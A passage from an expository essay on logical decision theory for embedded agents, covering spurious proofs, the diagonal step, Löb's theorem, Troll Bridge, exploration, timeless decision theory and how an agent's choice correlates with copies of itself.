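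The agent never uses the diagonal step in making this choice. The step matters because of what the agent would do if S proved too much. S cannot prove the second lemma, because it cannot prove its own soundness. The agent therefore cannot deduce its choice in S, but an outsider who trusts S can predict it.

The proof requires S to be sound, not just consistent. Suppose S is PA with the added axiom "PA is not consistent", Solovay's example of a consistent but unsound system. S proves its own inconsistency, so it also proves that every statement is provable in S, including "agent() ≠ 1". If the diagonal step checks 1 before 2, S therefore proves that the agent will return 1, and so that agent() ≠ 2. The real agent queries the oracle about 1 and finds no proof that agent() ≠ 1. It then queries the oracle about 2, finds that S proves the false statement "agent() ≠ 2", and returns 2, which means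 taking both boxes.

The oracle removes the arbitrary length limit from the code of Slepnev's 2010 agent. Slepnev thought it was a bigger problem that nobody could say exactly how spurious theorems differ from honest ones. With the oracle, he can at least prove that the agent chooses well in a precise sense, which is that if S proves what each act would yield, the agent returns the act with the highest utility. The proof also covers the twins in the prisoner's dilemma. Slepnev said he had no good account of games between different programs, or between players with different payoffs.

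### Doing without the oracle

No real agent has a halting oracle, and a deterministic agent without one cannot keep its choice unprovable, since anyone can run the program and write out the run as a proof. But Nesov (2012) points out in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* that the agent only has to avoid finding such a proof before it decides.

Let L be the length of the longer of the two honest proofs in Newcomb's problem, and suppose an agent that searches proofs in order of length needs at most N steps to check every proof up to length L. By then it will have found both honest proofs. The agent can begin by running this search for N steps and, if it finds a proof that it will make a particular choice, making the other choice instead. If the proof system is sound, the agent will find no such proof, so it cannot learn its choice during those N steps.

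This does not yet rule out a spurious proof. The agent might find a proof of length L or less that returning 1 yields 0, without combining it with the genuine proof that returning 1 yields a million. Together, the two prove that agent() ≠ 1, and the combined proof is slightly longer than 2L. Nesov therefore extends the protected search to M steps, enough to cover all proofs of that length. If the spurious proof existed, the protected search would find the combined proof, and the agent would return 1, making the proof's conclusion false. So if the system is sound, there is no spurious proof of length L or less, and the agent takes one box.

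If L is 1,000 symbols, the protected search has to cover proofs of a little over 2,000 symbols. Doubling the length of a string squares the number of possible strings, so the search is much more than twice as large.

A reader called endoself objected that the length of the protected search is part of the agent's code, so changing it could change the length of proofs about the agent, and therefore L. Nesov accepted this. In Newcomb's problem, L stays the same because the honest proofs don't depend on what is inside agent(). In general, one needs a value of L that is still large enough after the agent has extended its search to cover proofs of length up to 2L. Sometimes no such value exists. For example, if an honest proof had to trace the whole protected search of M steps, the proof would be at least M steps long, and the search could not cover all proofs up to twice that length.

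The diagonal step hides only the agent's own choice. In a prisoner's dilemma, an agent can't prove "I cooperate", but it can still prove "if I cooperate, my twin cooperates". Nesov calls such facts conditionally predictable and suggests also applying the same step to another agent's prediction.

### Looking for the best outcome first

The diagonal step looks like an awkward addition to a rule about comparing utilities. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, asks whether an agent could do without it by searching in a sensible order. His agent also has an oracle. For each act, it goes through a list of possible utilities and keeps the first one it can prove.

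Suppose the list begins with 0 for the $10 bill and with 5 for the $5 bill. Suppose also that PA proves the agent will not take the $10. Then, for every number on the list, PA proves that taking the $10 yields that number, so the agent keeps the first one, 0. For the $5 bill it keeps 5, so it does not take the $10. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so by Löb's theorem PA proves, without the second supposition, that the agent will not take the $10, and the agent takes the $5.

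Benson-Tilsen proves that for each act, the agent always keeps either the first utility on the list or the true one, and uses this to work out which act it will choose. The only search order that guarantees the best available choice, whatever the true utilities are, tries the highest possible utility first for every act, or infinity if there is no highest. An agent that proved it would not do some act would then rate that act at that value and do it. This order is the diagonal step in another form, and Benson-Tilsen concludes that agents of this simple kind can guarantee the best available choice only by playing chicken.

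He does not like the conclusion. The agent seems to be sabotaging its own self-knowledge, and it is unclear whether an agent that could edit its code would keep the rule. For an agent that uses probabilities, the obvious version of the rule is to take any action to which it assigns probability zero. This may achieve very little, because in one framework for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, it might only raise the action's probability from zero to something infinitely small.

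Slepnev reached a similar design by a different method in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (2017), which he posted under the name cousin_it. He used provability logic, which adds the symbol □, read as "PA proves", to the ordinary logic of "and", "or" and "not" (*A primer on provability logic*). His simplest agent is a single sentence A, and the outcome it aims for is another sentence, O. A is true if and only if PA proves "A implies O".

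If O is the same sentence as A, PA trivially proves "A implies A", so A and O are both true. If O is "not A", then A is true only if PA proves "A implies not A", which is equivalent to "not A". If A were true, PA would therefore have proved a falsehood. PA does not prove falsehoods, so A is false and O is again true. The agent gets the outcome it aims for in both cases, although O does not refer to causes or effects.

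The full version chooses among several acts by collecting every provable sentence of the form "if I do a, the outcome is o" and picking the act with the best outcome, as the 2010 agent did. It includes the diagonal step only implicitly, as Demski noted in a comment, because an agent that could prove it would not do some act could also prove that the act leads to the best outcome.

Fallenstein pointed out in another comment that this agent may still find spurious proofs, but only harmless ones. Suppose the agent is choosing between $5 and $10 and breaks ties in favour of the $10. PA proves that taking the $10 yields $10. No outcome is better, so PA also proves that the agent will take the $10. PA therefore proves, spuriously, that taking the $5 would also yield $10. The two options tie, so the agent takes the $10. This agent can prove what it will do before doing it and still choose well,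 rather like the woman in Hieronymi's example who is sure that she will adopt.

The design works only if there is a best possible outcome. Suppose utilities have no upper limit, and PA proves that the agent will not choose anything. Then PA proves that every act yields every utility, so there is no highest utility, and the agent does not choose anything. By Löb's theorem, PA does prove that the agent will not choose anything, so it never does. Benson-Tilsen's agent avoids the problem by putting infinity at the top of each list.

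### Other routes to a contradiction

*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* objects that a spurious proof need not mention the agent's choice. An agent might always picture a number just before choosing it. Someone with scans of its brain might then prove that it will picture a 5, without first proving anything about its choice. Assuming that it chooses 10 implies that it pictures a 10 as well as a 5, and from this contradiction one can prove that choosing 10 leads to any utility.

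This is a good objection to an agent that checks only for short proofs about its choice, but it fails against Slepnev's agent with the oracle. If S proves that the agent will picture a 5, and that it would picture a 10 before choosing 10, then S also proves that it will not choose 10. The diagonal step would then make it choose 10, so a sound S cannot prove both things. An agent without an oracle is safe only if its protected search is long enough to combine the two proofs into a proof that it will not choose 10.

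Fallenstein found a case that the oracle does not fix. Returning 2 always gives 5. Returning 1 gives 10, unless PA proves that agent() ≠ 1, in which case it gives 0. If PA proved this, the agent would use the diagonal step and return 1, making PA unsound. So PA does not prove it, and returning 1 seems to give 10, yet an agent that uses PA returns 2.

The reason is again Löb's theorem, applied to the sentence "if agent() = 1, then PA proves that agent() ≠ 1". Suppose PA proves this sentence. Then PA also proves that returning 1 gives utility 0. Now suppose the agent returns 1. Comparing utilities would not lead it to do so, because 5 is more than 0, so it must have used the diagonal step. The agent uses that step only if PA proves that agent() ≠ 1. So if the sentence is provable, it is true, and by Löb's theorem it is provable. The agent therefore concludes that returning 1 gives utility 0,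 and chooses the action that gives 5.

The problem is easier to see in terms of models. A model of PA is any structure in which all its axioms are true. The ordinary whole numbers are one, but there are also non-standard models, which contain extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones. In some of these, an extra number counts as the code of a proof that does not really exist, such as a proof of 0 = 1. PA proves exactly what is true in all its models. So when the agent uses PA to work out what would happen if it returned 1, the answer must hold in every model in which it does return 1.

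The diagonal step ensures that there is at least one model in which the agent returns 1. But if the agent does not really return 1, all such models are non-standard, and in them it returns 1 because a "proof" that it won't has triggered the diagonal step. So when the agent evaluates returning 1, it evaluates a case in which it acts against a proof about itself. This does no harm in Newcomb's problem, where world() depends only on what the agent returns, but in Fallenstein's problem world() also depends on why the agent returns it.

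A world that assigns utility according to what PA can prove is contrived, and an agent with stronger axioms than PA can escape this argument. But someone could write the same problem for those axioms. The agent also has no sign of trouble, because it finds exactly one utility for each act.

Non-standard models also cause trouble in a more ordinary setting, the prisoner's dilemma. In any model where PA is inconsistent, the agent takes whichever action its diagonal step checks first. Suppose two players have the same program, except that one checks defecting first and the other checks cooperating first. In these models the first defects and the second cooperates, so neither can prove that the other will match its choice. With typical payoffs, at least one of them never finds the proofs it needs and makes no choice.

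### Acting at random now and then

Evidential decision theory has a similar problem because it cannot evaluate acts that have probability zero. The usual remedy is for the agent to act at random on rare occasions. Every act then has a positive probability, and the agent cannot prove that it won't take a particular act. Demski and Garrabrant call this epsilon-exploration, after the Greek letter used for small quantities.

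An agent can assign an action a positive probability and still misjudge its consequences. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the left path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, which would make it insane and have many other bad consequences. So it expects disaster on the right and goes left. If this is the only reason it ever goes left, it has made the same kind of mistake as the agent that takes the $5.

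Deliberate exploration is better, because the agent sees what happens when it chooses the other option. It must not be able to tell in advance when it will explore, or it may treat those occasions as special and learn nothing from them about its ordinary choices. Even then, the results can mislead it. Suppose an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. Stealing once at random may go unpunished, because the interviewer could not have predicted it or treats it as a freak event. But if the agent concluded from this that stealing is worthwhile and made it a policy, it would not get the job.

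In Newcomb's problem, much depends on whether the copies explore together. Suppose each of the two calls to agent() has a 1% chance of picking a number at random, independently of the other. An agent that knows its usual choice can calculate what each act would yield:

| Usual choice | Value of taking one box | Value of taking both |
|---|---|---|
| One box | $995,000 | $996,000 |
| Both boxes | $5,000 | $6,000 |

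Taking both boxes earns $1,000 more in each row, because the agent learns nothing from its own random departure about what the predictor's copy did. The agent ends up taking both boxes, like the learners that Bell and colleagues studied. If the two calls share their random numbers, taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000, so the agent takes one. Slepnev raised the issue of shared random numbers when a reader of his 2011 post suggested randomising. He thought it unrealistic to assume that separate players in a prisoner's dilemma would share them.

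### Troll Bridge

In *Troll Bridge*, Abram Demski describes a problem that none of these remedies solves, and credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge, for a utility of 10, or wade through the stream, for a utility of 0. A troll under the bridge will blow it up, for a utility of −10, if the agent crosses for a bad reason. In the first version, the troll blows up the bridge if and only if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives an earlier form of the problem, with the same structure but no troll.

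The agent takes whichever act has the highest utility that it can prove, and stays off the bridge if it can prove nothing useful. It reasons in PA as follows:

1. Suppose PA proves that crossing yields −10, and suppose the agent crosses anyway.
2. It crosses only if it has also proved a better utility for crossing. Crossing cannot yield both, so PA proves that the agent does not cross.
3. PA can also check the proof that made the agent cross, so it proves that the agent does cross.
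4. PA is therefore inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and crossing yields −10.
5. So if PA proves that crossing yields −10, then crossing does yield −10. By Löb's theorem, PA proves it.

The agent takes the stream. Demski objects to its certainty that the bridge would explode, when it ought to be unsure. The agent reasons as if it could make arithmetic inconsistent by crossing the bridge. He does not object to the choice itself, because an agent that acts only on proofs cannot prove that PA is consistent, and so has no proof that the bridge is safe.

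One reader argued that the agent's reasoning was sane, because an agent that crosses must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore that its own logic is consistent. Only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency, so the agent should not cross. Demski replied that a chess player considering a move has to work out where it leads without first assuming that she would be mad to make it. Otherwise she might reject the move only because it looks mad, when her rejecting it is the only reason it looks mad.

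The case for the reader's view is weaker once the agent can weigh risks. In Demski's second version, the agent has probabilities and is certain of whatever it can prove. The agent's diagonal step makes it cross if it assigns zero probability to crossing, and the troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses for this reason. If the agent can prove that crossing yields −10, it expects −10 from crossing, so it would cross only because of the diagonal step, and the troll would blow up the bridge. By Löb's theorem, the agent can therefore prove that crossing yields −10. It would refuse to cross even if an explosion yielded −0.000001 instead of −10, because it is certain the explosion would happen and so does not treat it as a risk.

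Exploration does not help either. Demski regards it as a close relative of the diagonal step, in which the agent does whatever it has proved it will not do. That rule extends naturally to doing whatever has probability zero, then whatever has a probability below some small number, and then occasionally something at random. A troll who thinks random exploration is a bad reason for crossing will blow up the bridge whenever the agent explores, and the proof then works as before. An agent that learns from experience and also looks for proofs might cross safely for a long time, getting 10 each time, until it finds the proof and never crosses again.

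An agent that learns by trial and error without logic may also do badly, because the troll punishes it each time it crosses the bridge to explore. But if it starts out confident enough that crossing is good, it keeps crossing and avoids this problem. Only agents that reason about their own reasoning become certain that crossing leads to the explosion, whatever they believed at first.

Demski calls the result a catch-22 because agents fall for spurious proofs without the diagonal step and for Troll Bridge with it. Spurious proofs are much more common than trolls. One possible response is that the problem is too hard. Another is to loosen the link between proof and belief. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* notes that an agent that reasons logically "but with some looseness" can happen to block the proof.

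Eisenstat presented Troll Bridge as an argument for causal decision theory in a broad sense, which covers any theory with its own account of what would happen if the agent acted differently. The agents that fail all assess crossing by adding "I cross" to what they know and seeing what follows. They mostly learn about themselves this way, namely that their logic must have failed. An agent can leave that information out and cross the bridge if someone supplies it with a separate account of what crossing would lead to.

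## Treating one's own decision procedure as an unknown component

The agents at Troll Bridge refuse to cross because they consider what crossing would reveal about their own reasoning. An agent that uses the black-box treatment leaves this out. While evaluating an act, it considers only which outputs its procedure might return, where in the world the output has effects, and what it knows about the rest of the world. It sets aside how the procedure arrives at an output, including the fact that the procedure picks the best option, and anything this implies about which output it will return.

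The agent may still have all this information. Someone who connects a thermostat to a furnace can work out what the furnace will do if the switch closes and what it will do if the switch stays open. She doesn't need to know how the thermostat senses heat, and she can compare the two cases even if the setting guarantees that the switch will close tonight.

The legitimate proofs in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* already treat the agent's decision procedure as unknown, because they use only the code of the world program. Spurious proofs rely on the agent's code, so an agent that never looked at its own code could not find them. But it might also miss some of the places where its output matters.

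### Replacing the agent with a variable

The simplest way to apply the treatment is to rewrite the world program with a variable x wherever agent() stood. The agent runs the new program for every possible value of x and returns the best one. In Newcomb's problem, with 1 for one box and 2 for both, this looks as follows:

```
def world_if(x):
    prediction = x
    opaque = 1000000 if prediction == 1 else 0
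    act = x
    return opaque + (1000 if act == 2 else 0)

def agent():
    return max([1, 2], key=world_if)
```

The last line compares world_if(1), which is 1,000,000, with world_if(2), which is 1,000, and returns the x that gives more. So agent() returns 1, and the actual world program pays out the million.

This agent never reasons from a false premise. It can calculate world_if(2) even though "agent() = 2" is false, because the calculation doesn't depend on what agent() returns. In the choice between $5 and $10, world_if(x) is x, so the agent takes the $10.

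The method works even for a program that has no real choice. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) consider a program that always returns Low, in a world that yields 3 for High, 2 for Medium and 1 for Low. A proof search for the program's best option may recommend Medium, because Peano Arithmetic proves that the program never returns Medium and therefore proves that returning Medium would yield 3. Substitution gives the correct values and recommends High.

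In Newcomb's problem, the agent has to replace both calls to agent(), the one that stands for its act and the one that stands for the prediction. If it replaces only the first, running world_if runs agent(), which runs world_if again, and so on forever. The agent could avoid this loop by treating the prediction as a fixed but unknown number. But then taking both boxes adds $1,000 whatever the number is, which is the causal decision theorist's argument for two-boxing.

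A variable also leaves out everything about the procedure except its output, so the black-box treatment suits worlds where only the output matters. Soares and Fallenstein mention an agent that might overheat, where some actions require more computation than others. The variable x represents only the output, so world_if cannot account for the heat. They raise the problem for causal decision theory, which also represents the agent's act as a single point in its model, but it applies equally to substitution. Substitution also cannot account for a troll who cares why the agent crosses the bridge.

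### Copies in disguise

Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, changes one line of the world program:

```
def world2():
    prediction = agent2()
    opaque = 1000000 if prediction == 1 else 0
    act = agent()
    return opaque + (1000 if act == 2 else 0)
```

The new program agent2() always returns the same number as agent(), but its code may look completely different. An agent that searches world2() for its own name or code finds only one of the two places where its output matters. It reasons that taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whatever agent2() returns, so it returns 2. Then agent2() also returns 2, and the agent gets $1,000 instead of $1 million.

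In Nesov's next version, world3(action), the prediction still comes from agent2(), but the program takes the agent's action as an input. The problem is the same, but the input now looks like the only thing the agent controls. Nesov recommends replacing the input with agent() again, which leaves a program with no inputs. The agent then has to work out from scratch what depends on its choice.

If the agent can prove from the code that agent2() = agent(), it can then prove the same two theorems about world2() that Slepnev's agent proved about world(). Nesov calls the pair a "moral argument" for returning 1, because an agent that proves them is justified in acting on them. The agent usually cannot infer whether "agent() = 1" is true, but it can make the sentence true by returning 1, which also makes everything that follows from the sentence true.

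He calls this ambient control because the agent controls its environment "not from any given location, but potentially from anywhere". Nobody has to tell the agent where its copies are. The problem also doesn't need to specify the utility of outcomes that won't happen, because the only utility in it is the number that world2() returns. Slepnev based the agent in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* on this idea.

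Under ambient control, the agent's decision procedure is only partly a black box, because the agent has to study its own code to prove that agent2() = agent(). Studying its code may also lead it to spurious proofs, so such agents need the diagonal step or another safeguard. One reader of Slepnev's work suggested splitting the process into two stages. The agent would first use its code only to recognise copies of itself and replace each one with a symbol, then solve the problem without using its code again.

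In the first stage, the agent has to recognise its copies without relying on what they return. Suppose it could already prove that agent() = 1. It could then prove that agent() equals any other program that returns 1, such as one that counts the Earth's moons. If it treated that program as a copy and replaced it too, it would conclude that its choice determines how many moons the Earth has.

*Decision Theories*, a post on LessWrong, notes that, because of the halting problem, any method of inferring which parts of the world depend on an agent's decision procedure must sometimes fail. An agent that misses a copy of itself may get no warning, and in world2() it would take both boxes.

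### Cutting the output from its causes

Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory applies the black-box treatment to a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Suppose rain makes a pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. Someone who finds the pavement wet can infer that it has probably rained, while someone who wets it with a hose cannot infer this but should still expect it to be slippery. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's method represents using the hose by deleting the arrows that lead into "wet", setting "wet" to true and recalculating only its effects.

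Causal decision theory models a choice as an intervention on the agent's physical act. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, models it as an intervention on the output of the computation that produces the act. In his version of Newcomb's problem, Andy is a person whose mind runs on a computer. Soon after 7 a.m. the experimenters copy him, see what the copy chooses, and fill or empty the opaque box accordingly. Andy makes his own choice at 8. His causal graph has one node for the output of Andy's decision process, with arrows to both the copy's choice and Andy's, because both run the same computation. If we set the node to "one box", the experimenters fill the box and Andy gets $1,000,000. If we set it to "both", they leave it empty and he gets $1,000.

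Written like the earlier formulas, with O for a possible outcome, the rule is:

TDT(A) = Σ P(this computation returns A > O) · u(O)

The causal formula scores A by what would happen if the agent did A, while this one scores A by what would happen if the computation now evaluating the formula returned A. Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) states the second approach as advice: "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement".

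Yudkowsky insists that choices still have causes despite the cut, and that people predict each other successfully because of this. Outside the evaluation, Andy can use the whole graph. If he thinks it 60% likely that he will take one box, he should think it 60% likely that the box is full, just as an onlooker with the same information would. Yudkowsky contrasts him with Bob, a causal decision theorist who has watched the predictor succeed a thousand times. Bob expects anyone else who takes one box to find the million, but expects to find nothing if he takes one box himself.

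### The actions worth 6 and 7

The AI researcher Gary Drescher devised an example that shows what the cut prevents. As Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009) tells it, an agent has numbered actions, and each is worth its own number. The agent has already worked out that A7 is worth 7. It then considers A6:

1. Suppose I choose A6.
2. I always choose an action of the highest value.
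3. A7 is worth 7.
4. So A6 must be worth at least 7.

In fact A6 is worth 6. The reasoning would be fine for an observer who didn't know the value of A6 and saw the agent choose it, because the choice would be good evidence that A6 was at least as good as A7. Philosophers illustrate a similar distinction with President Kennedy's assassination. If Oswald did not shoot Kennedy, someone else did, but it doesn't follow that if Oswald had not shot him, someone else would have.

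In a causal graph, the values of the actions influence the agent's calculation, the calculation determines the output, and the output has consequences. In step 4, the agent reasons backwards from the output to the calculation. The cut deletes the arrow between them, so supposing that the output is A6 no longer implies anything about how the agent reached it. The agent can only reason forwards to the consequences of A6, which are worth 6, so it chooses A7.

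The cut also blocks other backward inferences. Yudkowsky imagines a gene that makes people chew gum and makes them prone to fatal throat abscesses. Chewing gum gives some protection. Among people with the gene, 89% of those who chew gum die, compared with 99% of those who don't. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. The gene is a cause of the choice, not an effect, so supposing that the output is "chew" does not make the gene more likely, and the agent chews gum for the protection.

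The agent still has to infer some things about other computations from a supposed output. If it supposes that it chooses A6, it should infer that its copies also choose A6, but not that A6 is better than A7. Yudkowsky considered two ways to allow the first inference without the second. The agent could separate conclusions about physical machines from conclusions inside its own logic, or it could order logical facts the way causes precede effects, with "A6 is better than A7" before "the output is A6". He regarded the problem as unsolved. Dai thought a simpler method might work. The agent would assume that A6 is best while predicting what similar agents will do, then drop the assumption before calculating what A6 is worth.

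### Stopping the regress

Yudkowsky suggests that the cut may also be necessary to stop an infinite regress. To evaluate A6, the agent has to predict a world that contains the agent. If it predicts its own behaviour by working out what it will choose, it has to evaluate A6 again, and so on. With the cut, the agent does not have to calculate its output, because the supposition already supplies it.

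This is a good reason to suppose an output instead of calculating one. It also explains why cutting only the physical act may not be enough, since an agent that wants to know the predictor's forecast would still have to work out its own output. An agent can also stop a regress without the cut, either by searching for proofs only up to a fixed length or, if it is a causal agent, by using a rough credence about the forecast instead of calculating it.

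Drescher thought his example showed that an agent needs some rule about which facts to hold fixed when it considers an option. He had proposed letting the agent choose this rule for itself. It would ignore whichever facts led to the best outcome when ignored, and repeat this until its choice stopped changing.

Yudkowsky replied that the agent already needs a decision theory to judge which omissions lead to the best outcome, and that different starting theories can lead to different rules. An agent that uses causal decision theory to choose its omissions at 7 a.m. will decide to one-box for predictors who examine its code after 7, because its new code will influence them, but to keep two-boxing for those who examined it earlier. This rule is stable. Drescher agreed that his proposal was "too simpleminded to be correct". An agent can therefore discover the black-box treatment by looking for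 what works only if it already has a suitable idea of what its choice affects.

### Returning Y instead of Z

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai asks how to design the program S that turns an agent's input X into its output Y. Running S would not answer this, because the question is what S should be. Dai therefore treats S as a black box and asks what would follow if it returned Y instead of Z on input X.

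Any program that calls S on X would receive Y instead of Z, and the agent can trace the difference through the rest of that program. Dai calls these effects the computational consequences of the choice. The choice's logical consequences also include its effects through equivalent programs such as agent2(), and through programs that are only partly related to S. For example, if a predictor's program returns the first digit of S's output, changing S's output from 10 to 11 would not change what the predictor returns, but changing it from 10 to 01 would.

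Dai's agent has a list of programs that it cares about and a utility function over how they all run. If E is one possible history of all these programs, the value of returning Y is:

value(Y) = Σ P_Y(E) · U(E)

P_Y(E) is the probability of that history if S returns Y. The agent returns the Y with the highest value. Dai assigns the calculation of P_Y to a "mathematical intuition subroutine" without explaining how to do it, and treats reasoning under mathematical uncertainty as an open problem. His formula handles the disguised predictor without a special rule for finding copies, but only if the subroutine can detect that agent2() depends on the choice.

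### Supposing a mathematical falsehood

The output of a deterministic program is a mathematical fact, like the product of two numbers. If agent() returns 1, supposing that it returns 2 is like supposing that a multiplication has a different answer. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* calls such logically impossible suppositions counterpossibles, and they may be meaningless.

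Yudkowsky answers that an agent can reason about an impossible situation as long as it does not know that the situation is impossible. Before anyone had proved Fermat's last theorem, mathematicians could reason coherently about what would follow if it were false. Similarly, a deciding agent imagines one world for each option. Only one of these worlds is possible, but the agent does not yet know which. Yudkowsky thinks causal decision theorists do something worse when they imagine Andy taking one box while his exact copy takes both, because they can already see that this is impossible. He also says that the node in his graph represents the agent's uncertainty about what a computation returns, and does not commit him to a Platonic realm of computations that change the physical world.

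This defence depends on the agent not knowing its choice. Yudkowsky says that an agent does not know its decision as a logical fact if it allows even a tiny chance that more thought will change the decision. The defence therefore applies to the woman who is confident she will adopt a child, but not to an agent that has proved what it will do.

Uncertainty about the output also does not determine which other facts should change with it. Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic an algorithm violates when it returns something that it does not return, and how this affects other algorithms. If agent() = 1 is a theorem, then adding agent() = 2 implies that 1 = 2, unless some other statement is dropped. The black-box treatment drops the link between the agent's code and its output. This rule is clear, but it does not determine which other programs should share the new output.

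Mathematicians seem able to draw useful conclusions from suppositions that might be impossible. Yudkowsky points out that they knew the Taniyama conjecture implied Fermat's last theorem before they knew whether the conjecture was true. They found this informative, although "2 = 1 implies Fermat's last theorem" is equally valid in formal logic. He has no theory of why only the first implication is informative. His decision theory assumes a module that can reason this way, and he calls the module "magic" as a reminder that he does not understand it.

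Substitution seems to avoid the problem, because world_if(2) is an ordinary calculation and involves no false supposition. But the problem returns when someone has to write world_if. Suppose agent() and agent2() both return 1. Rewriting world2() in two different ways gives these results:

| | x = 1 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Replace agent() only | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Replace agent() and agent2() | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

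Both versions are correct about the choice the agent actually makes and differ only about the choice it does not make, so observing what happens cannot show which one to use. Deciding which programs to replace therefore amounts to asking what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently.

### Where the component ends

The economist Robin Hanson further objected in *What Program Are You?* (2009) that no unique program corresponds to a physical object, because the object can be divided into program and data in many ways. If an agent regards the laws of physics as its program and everything else as data, then every object runs the same program, and the agent should choose as though it controlled them all. An agent that counts every detail of its present state as part of its program controls only itself. Timeless decision theory would prescribe different choices for these two agents,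 and Hanson saw nothing in the theory to decide between the two ways of dividing program from data.

Yudkowsky replied with the example of a pocket calculator. Someone who types in 3 + 3 and sees a 6 can take this as a fact about the sum, as a fact about what circuits of this kind do, or as proof that 3 + 3 is even. She may infer something different about another calculator from each interpretation, but if her reasoning is sound, the inferences will not contradict each other. An agent likewise doesn't have to decide which program it is, so long as it reasons correctly about what follows from its output. It also wouldn't conclude that it controls the laws of physics, because if every option seems compatible with physics, supposing that it chooses one of them implies nothing about physics.

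The comparison is weaker than it looks because the calculator actually shows a 6, and true statements cannot contradict each other. But an agent mostly considers outputs it will not return, and different interpretations of a false supposition can lead to contradictory conclusions. Yudkowsky conceded in the same discussion that an agent cannot treat a supposed output exactly like an observed one, and gave Drescher's example as the reason. His reply therefore makes Hanson's problem part of the unsolved problem of reasoning from such suppositions.

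Other readers suggested taking the division between program and data as given, just as decision theory takes an agent's utilities as given. This is reasonable for an artificial agent, whose designers will have already separated its decision procedure from its data. Hanson objected that the division rarely seemed obvious to him, and asked which part of himself was program and which was data.

One reader proposed that the program is whatever we can fully control and hold constant across all the situations in the problem. To decide how a company should act in a market, we can treat everything that determines the company's behaviour as a black box. If the company's internal politics matter, we draw the box around only the person making the decision, and if she doubts her willpower, part of her mind is outside it. This fits how people usually frame decisions, but it makes the boundary depend on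 the question someone is asking, so it gives no fixed answer to whether a distant program counts as the agent.

Causal decision theory also needs a boundary. Another reader pointed out that a player in the prisoner's dilemma could identify with both prisoners and choose among all four pairs of acts. Hardly anyone does this, because the players have separate bodies. Timeless decision theory has more trouble drawing the boundary because it cannot rely on bodies. In Demski and Garrabrant's description, the embedded agent Emmy is "the universe poking itself", so nothing in her world marks where a variable for her output should go.

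### When all the copies are already marked

One could also object that the treatment assumes the answer it is supposed to find, and Yudkowsky discusses this objection to his graph. Once the prediction and the act depend on the same node, or on the same x, solving Newcomb's problem only requires comparing 1,000,000 with 1,000. The hard part is deciding that they share a node or an x, and whoever set up the problem this way has already done that.

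He replies that an accurate graph needs the shared node whether or not it favours one-boxing. Someone who had read both programs without running them would expect the predictor's result to match Andy's, and a graph without a common node would not represent this. A causal decision theorist could accept this graph as accurate and still deny that an agent should choose as though it controlled the node.

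The reply does not explain how an agent could draw the graph by itself. Yudkowsky admits that this would be very difficult, since learning causal graphs from data is hard even when they contain no logical facts. Soares and Fallenstein note that the agent would have to recognise its own algorithm in a world of molecules, where the algorithm may be written in an unfamiliar programming language or deliberately obscured. A proof search does not need a separate method for this, because a proof that links the agent's output to its utility also identifies where the agent is in the world, but the search has to look inside the black box.

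The complaint is fair for Newcomb's problem in its simplest form, where little is left to do once someone has marked the copies. In other problems, marking the copies is not enough. Soares and Fallenstein describe a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent who does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If the opponent's choice depends on the agent's output in this way, the expected values are:

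cooperate: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6

defect: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

So the agent should cooperate, even though its opponent is not a copy of it. If the opponent's program calls agent() and then sometimes reverses the result, the agent can still replace that call with x. But an opponent might use a rough model of the agent's behavior. Its program would then contain no copy of the agent to replace, even though its choice would still be correlated with the agent's.

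## How other parts of the world can be correlated with the agent's choice

Two events are correlated when learning about one changes the probability of the other. Usually this is because one influences the other or because something in the past influenced both. Yudkowsky uses a pair of pocket calculators to argue that an agent and its copy stay correlated even for someone who knows everything about the past they share.

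### Two calculators on two planets

Effects of an ordinary common cause can be correlated, but once you know the cause, you can't learn anything more about one effect from another. Yudkowsky illustrates this with envelopes. Someone puts the same number, from 1 to 6, in two envelopes and sends one to Mongolia and the other to Neptune. In each place a helper opens the envelope, rolls a die and announces the total. The totals are correlated. If the total in Mongolia is 10, the number is at least 4, so the total on Neptune must be at least 5. But if you watched the sender write a 4, you know that each total is 4 plus an unknown roll, and you learn nothing about one total from hearing the other.

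Suppose neither of two events causes the other, and you know the state of all their common causes but of none of their common effects. Your remaining uncertainty about one event must then be independent of your uncertainty about the other. Statisticians say that the common causes screen off one event from the other. If two coins in distant places land the same way a thousand times in a row, this rule implies that the list of known causes is incomplete, so people look for a hidden cause.

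Suppose a factory builds two calculators, sets both to compute 123 × 456, and ships one to Mars and the other to Venus. You inspect every part of both before they leave, but you don't do the multiplication. If you then hear that the display on Mars shows 56,088, you will expect the same number on Venus. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* points out that your uncertainty about the two displays is therefore not independent. Yet the rule seems to require that it is, because you know the state of everything physical that the calculators have in common.

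Yudkowsky also illustrates this with a bet. Suppose two calculators are about to compute 678 × 987, and a reliable friend tells you that the product is either 669,186 or 669,168. You think each is 50% likely. If the displays were independent, the first would show 669,186 and the second 669,168 with 25% probability, so a ticket that pays $100 in that event would be worth $25. Yudkowsky would not pay ten cents for it, because it pays only if a calculator makes an error.

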